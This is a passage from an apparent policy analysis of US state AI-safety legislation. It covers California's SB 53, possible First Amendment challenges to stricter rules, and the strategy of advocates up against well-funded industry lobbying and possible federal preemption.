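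Advocates have not prepared much for the First Amendment argument. Wiener's office argued for SB 53 by stressing the working group, the companies' existing promises and the absence of new liability. It had little reason to discuss the First Amendment, and did not, since the associations' main letter against the bill did not raise it either. The best defence of stricter rules is still the 2024 *Lawfare* article by three law professors. Anyone who wants to bring back a release rule, or to keep the risk assessments after *Sanchez*, will need a similar defence, and would benefit from showing a draft to EFF or FIRE before a company's lawyers read it.

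Out-organising the industry is expensive, and Leading the Future began with far more money than most advocacy groups will ever raise. Judging from Illinois, advocates could spend less by accepting a weak law in one state and adding a single duty in the next. This approach depends on the largest developers agreeing to each addition, and Lehane has already said where he thinks states should stop. It also depends on Congress leaving the states alone. ARI pointed out that California can amend its law in any session, while Congress may take years to update a federal law even when most people agree it is out of date.
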